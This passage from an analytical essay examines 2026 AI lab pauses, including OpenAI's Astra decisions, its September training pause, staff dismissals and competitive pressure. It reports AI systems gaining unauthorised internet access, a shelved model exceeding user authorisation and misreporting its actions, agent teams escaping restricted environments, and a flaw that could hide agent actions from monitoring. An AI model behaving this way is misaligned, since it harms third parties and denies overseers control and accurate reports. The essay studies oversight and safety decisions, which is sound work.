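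The dates suggest that the incident mattered more for the two-week pause. If the pause ended by 18 August, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI also later described this pause as following the incident. Staff may still have seen worrying early results for Astra before the pause, and those results may have mattered more for the large run, which OpenAI held back for longer.

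### Restarting after the estimate got worse

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and that it would release the model soon. OpenAI was therefore loosening its restrictions while its estimate of Astra's abilities had become more alarming.

This is consistent if the safeguards had improved enough. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's framework as requiring it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and the company now judged that it had them. The decision therefore depended on a second internal estimate, of whether the safeguards were adequate, and the evidence for that estimate was weaker.

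The evidence about Astra's capability was strong. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a new test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also watched Astra find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-protected software.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other protections, such as software that detects misuse and extra restrictions on suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be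 lower, but the refusal rate alone isn't enough to calculate it.

OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the July incident. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the runs, while Astra never did. The company called Astra its most aligned model so far. However, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

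These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests used different situations and a model can behave well in one and badly in another. OpenAI had built its test around an incident it already knew about and had specifically trained Astra to stay within its authorised scope. A leader who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too confident that the new model was safer than the old one.

### The September pause

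On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of its models misbehaving and said the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI did not announce a pause with this statement.

Four days later, a research model gained limited internet access during training that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

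In August, OpenAI said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert that it was a false alarm. In September the monitoring worked quickly, but staff seem to have responded more slowly than this rule intended, though the alert may not have been top priority. Even so, a leader who had counted on a stop within an hour would have been too optimistic about the safeguard.

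Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the training incident. The public learned of the pause on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, placed the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on government websites during the summer, which made the cause of the pause easy to misunderstand.

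OpenAI had promised to resume only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards. It did not say what result would justify this confidence, so its leaders could decide for themselves when they had met the condition.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. After July, the company had cut many of the connections that its models might use to reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard quotes OpenAI's finding that the agents got limited internet access through "almost every one of these services". OpenAI apparently overestimated how secure these environments were when it restarted its largest run in August.

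The company fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. According to Asianet Newsable, it said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors detecting it. That does not rule out a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. The testers were also AI systems. Engineers can check a flaw that an agent reports, but if it finds nothing, they have to assess how thoroughly it searched.

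OpenAI also decided to train its most advanced models without any internet access. This was probably its best reason for resuming, because it depends less on anyone's estimate of how the models will behave. For example, if staff think a model will try to get out in 1% of runs and that monitors will miss a tenth of the attempts, they expect one unnoticed attempt in 1,000 runs. If both figures are too low by a factor of three, they should expect nine. Without a working connection, an attempt would fail even if both estimates were wrong.

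Outsiders had little chance to examine these reasons before training resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

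### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. It sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it didn't always say accurately what it had done. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

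The model had also become more useful. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* explains that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task. Persistence helps when a model meets a harmless obstacle, but is dangerous when the obstacle is a deliberate restriction. An employee who described the model only as "better at finishing difficult tasks" would have been accurate but would have omitted the reason for not releasing it.

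In this case staff brought their leaders bad news about a valuable product shortly before its launch, and the leaders acted on it. The model was not the one involved in the 20 September incident, and customers did not have it yet, so none had complained. This is good evidence that internal estimates do not always favour continuing.

Although OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, after looking for the cause of the problems and training the model to behave better. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, came out the next day.

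The summer's incidents may also have made the leaders stricter. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, and releasing a model that ignored its limits would have strengthened his case. The same test results might have been good enough in the spring, but outsiders can't tell without knowing what score the company required before the incidents.

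### Anthropic and Meta

In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kinds of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in a post on 31 August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

Some of those stops were probably in force when Anthropic made its claim. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic stopped particular kinds of test and training environment, while OpenAI stopped a whole stage of training on its latest models. The cybersecurity test incidents that Anthropic had disclosed in July were the likely trigger.

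In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed its Muse model because of safety and security concerns. He cited the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down if individual companies could hold back a model when their own staff found a problem.

Letting each company decide whether to pause its own models is reasonable if its staff can recognise a dangerous model in time and the company will accept what it loses by waiting. But a delay at Meta doesn't protect anyone from a model that another company has wrongly judged safe. And if no company knows how to fix a problem, asking each one to fix its own model won't solve it.

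### Whether incidents or estimates triggered the pauses

These cases allow a rough test of whether incidents trigger pauses more often than estimates do. An incident here is a model doing something it shouldn't, outside a test designed to look for that behaviour.

| Decision | Trigger | What the company stopped | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Incidents | Internal use of one model | New controls |
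| OpenAI, July | Incident | Advanced models running code or using tools with internet access | Approval of each kind of work |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Estimate | Work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules | Each kind of work meeting the rules |
| OpenAI, two-week pause | Both, but mainly the incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Stronger security and monitoring |
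| OpenAI's largest run | Both | One training run | New security requirements, 28 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Incident | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Fixes and no internet access, 1 October |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Estimate | Release of one model | Nothing, as OpenAI cancelled the release |
| Anthropic, summer | Probably incidents | External cyber evaluations and some training environments | Unclear |
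| Meta's Muse | Unclear | Release of one model | Unclear |

If we leave out the mixed and unclear cases, incidents triggered four of the stops and estimates triggered two. That fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. If incidents and estimates were equally likely to trigger a stop, incidents would account for at least four out of six about a third of the time. The cases also aren't independent, since OpenAI made five of these six decisions.

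Incidents probably seem to cause a larger share of stops than they do, because those stops are more likely to become public. A company can hardly hide an incident that affects another organisation, but outsiders may never hear about a model it holds back after a bad test. If incidents and estimates each led to ten stops, and companies disclosed eight of the first kind and four of the second, the public would see the same two-to-one ratio.

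The table also leaves out occasions when no program was paused. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and in the same period it paused training twice. Most incidents evidently did not lead to a pause. OpenAI expressed doubt about the whole industry's safeguards in a statement on 16 September, but that did not lead to a pause either.

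Estimates and incidents differ more clearly in how much the company stopped. The two estimates each affected one model, while every stop that covered many models was at least partly a response to an incident. This makes sense because an estimate usually concerns a particular model, while an incident can reveal a weakness in the environment that all the models share. But OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in that environment within days once the company asked them to look. If it had asked them before restarting its largest run, an estimate could have triggered the wider stop before the September incident did.

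### Whether dissent reaches the leaders

An internal estimate is less useful to a leader if staff who disagree with it are afraid to say so. Around the time training resumed, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. The three say OpenAI's reasons were pretexts and it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, says a manager told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but didn't explain what he had done wrong. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its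 intellectual property. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for her work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove it.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's statement that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company declined to discuss the details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

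Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may have broken a rule that others also break, and the company may have enforced it more strictly because he was a critic. To find out, an independent reviewer would have to read the records and compare these cases with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The effect of the dismissals on other staff doesn't depend on who is right. If ten employees know about a flaw in the safeguards, and each has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an outside evaluator, the evaluator will hear about it 89% of the time. If the dismissals make people nervous and the chance falls to 5% each, she will hear about it only 40% of the time. Her estimate will become more reassuring even though the flaw remains. OpenAI could reduce this effect by writing down exactly what staff may tell evaluators, so that careful employees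 know they are safe.

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In September, while still there, he wrote that things were changing by the day but that he didn't know "whether we are changing fast enough", according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. In October he explained his resignation in an essay in *The Atlantic*. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company's approach to safety starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

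A safety employee who quit OpenAI criticized iterative deployment, the company's term for releasing a system, finding its faults and strengthening the safeguards. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

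Robinson and OpenAI agree that tests miss some problems, but disagree mainly about how bad the resulting failures will be. Iterative deployment worked fairly well for the experimental model, where OpenAI found the problem while only its own staff were using it. It worked less well in the Hugging Face incident, which harmed another company before OpenAI learned from it. Robinson expects failures to get worse as models become more capable, and if he is right, a company will eventually have one too severe to learn from.

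Some of the warnings clearly reached OpenAI's leaders. The three dismissed employees sent their letter to the company's board and safety committees, and an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also voiced doubts in public while in that role. In the software projects described earlier, managers softened the warnings before they reached the top, whereas the dispute at OpenAI was about how much to do in response.

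Public critics are also a poor sample of the staff. People who disagree strongly are more likely to resign and write about it, while those who find the safeguards adequate have little reason to publish anything. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone. A leader would learn more about what her staff think from an anonymous survey than from counting resignations.

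### Competition as another reason to continue

A company's leaders may continue a program because of their competitors even if they think the danger is serious. Suppose a chief executive would pause if the estimated risk were above 5%. If a rival would overtake her company during the pause and double the company's losses, her threshold rises to 10%. If her staff estimate the risk at 7%, she would pause if she had no rival and continue if she had one. The estimate is the same in both cases, so outsiders can't infer it from her decision.

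The best evidence that competition matters is that leaders have asked for a collective slowdown while not choosing to slow down alone. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, and Anthropic had earlier withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause because of what rivals might do. Leaders would not need such an agreement if they thought the risk was negligible. Axios reports that all the leading AI companies had signed a letter on pacing development, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

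A company gives up little by calling for a slowdown. It can look responsible by proposing one that it doesn't expect to happen, and a company that is ahead would benefit if everyone slowed down together. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of what its leaders believe.

OpenAI's actions could reflect either fear of losing its lead or an honest conclusion that its safeguards were ready. Its two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it resumed after the second one without waiting for outsiders to check the fixes. It also released another model the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

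OpenAI's August pause counts against the competition explanation, because Anthropic was saying publicly at the time that it had no need to pause. OpenAI also adopted the new monitoring without any agreement that its competitors would do the same. According to OpenAI, the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so a company with a fixed supply of computing power could do about 17% less of that work than a rival without such monitoring. Pressure from politicians and customers may have made this disadvantage easier to accept, since another incident could have harmed the company more than a short delay.

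Competition can also affect the risk estimate itself. Staff who know a rival is about to launch may look less hard for reasons to delay, and may sincerely report a lower risk. A chief executive can make this easier to notice by asking one group to estimate the danger of her model and another to estimate what rivals will do. If the first group's estimate falls whenever a competitor announces a new model, even though her own has not changed, she should distrust it.
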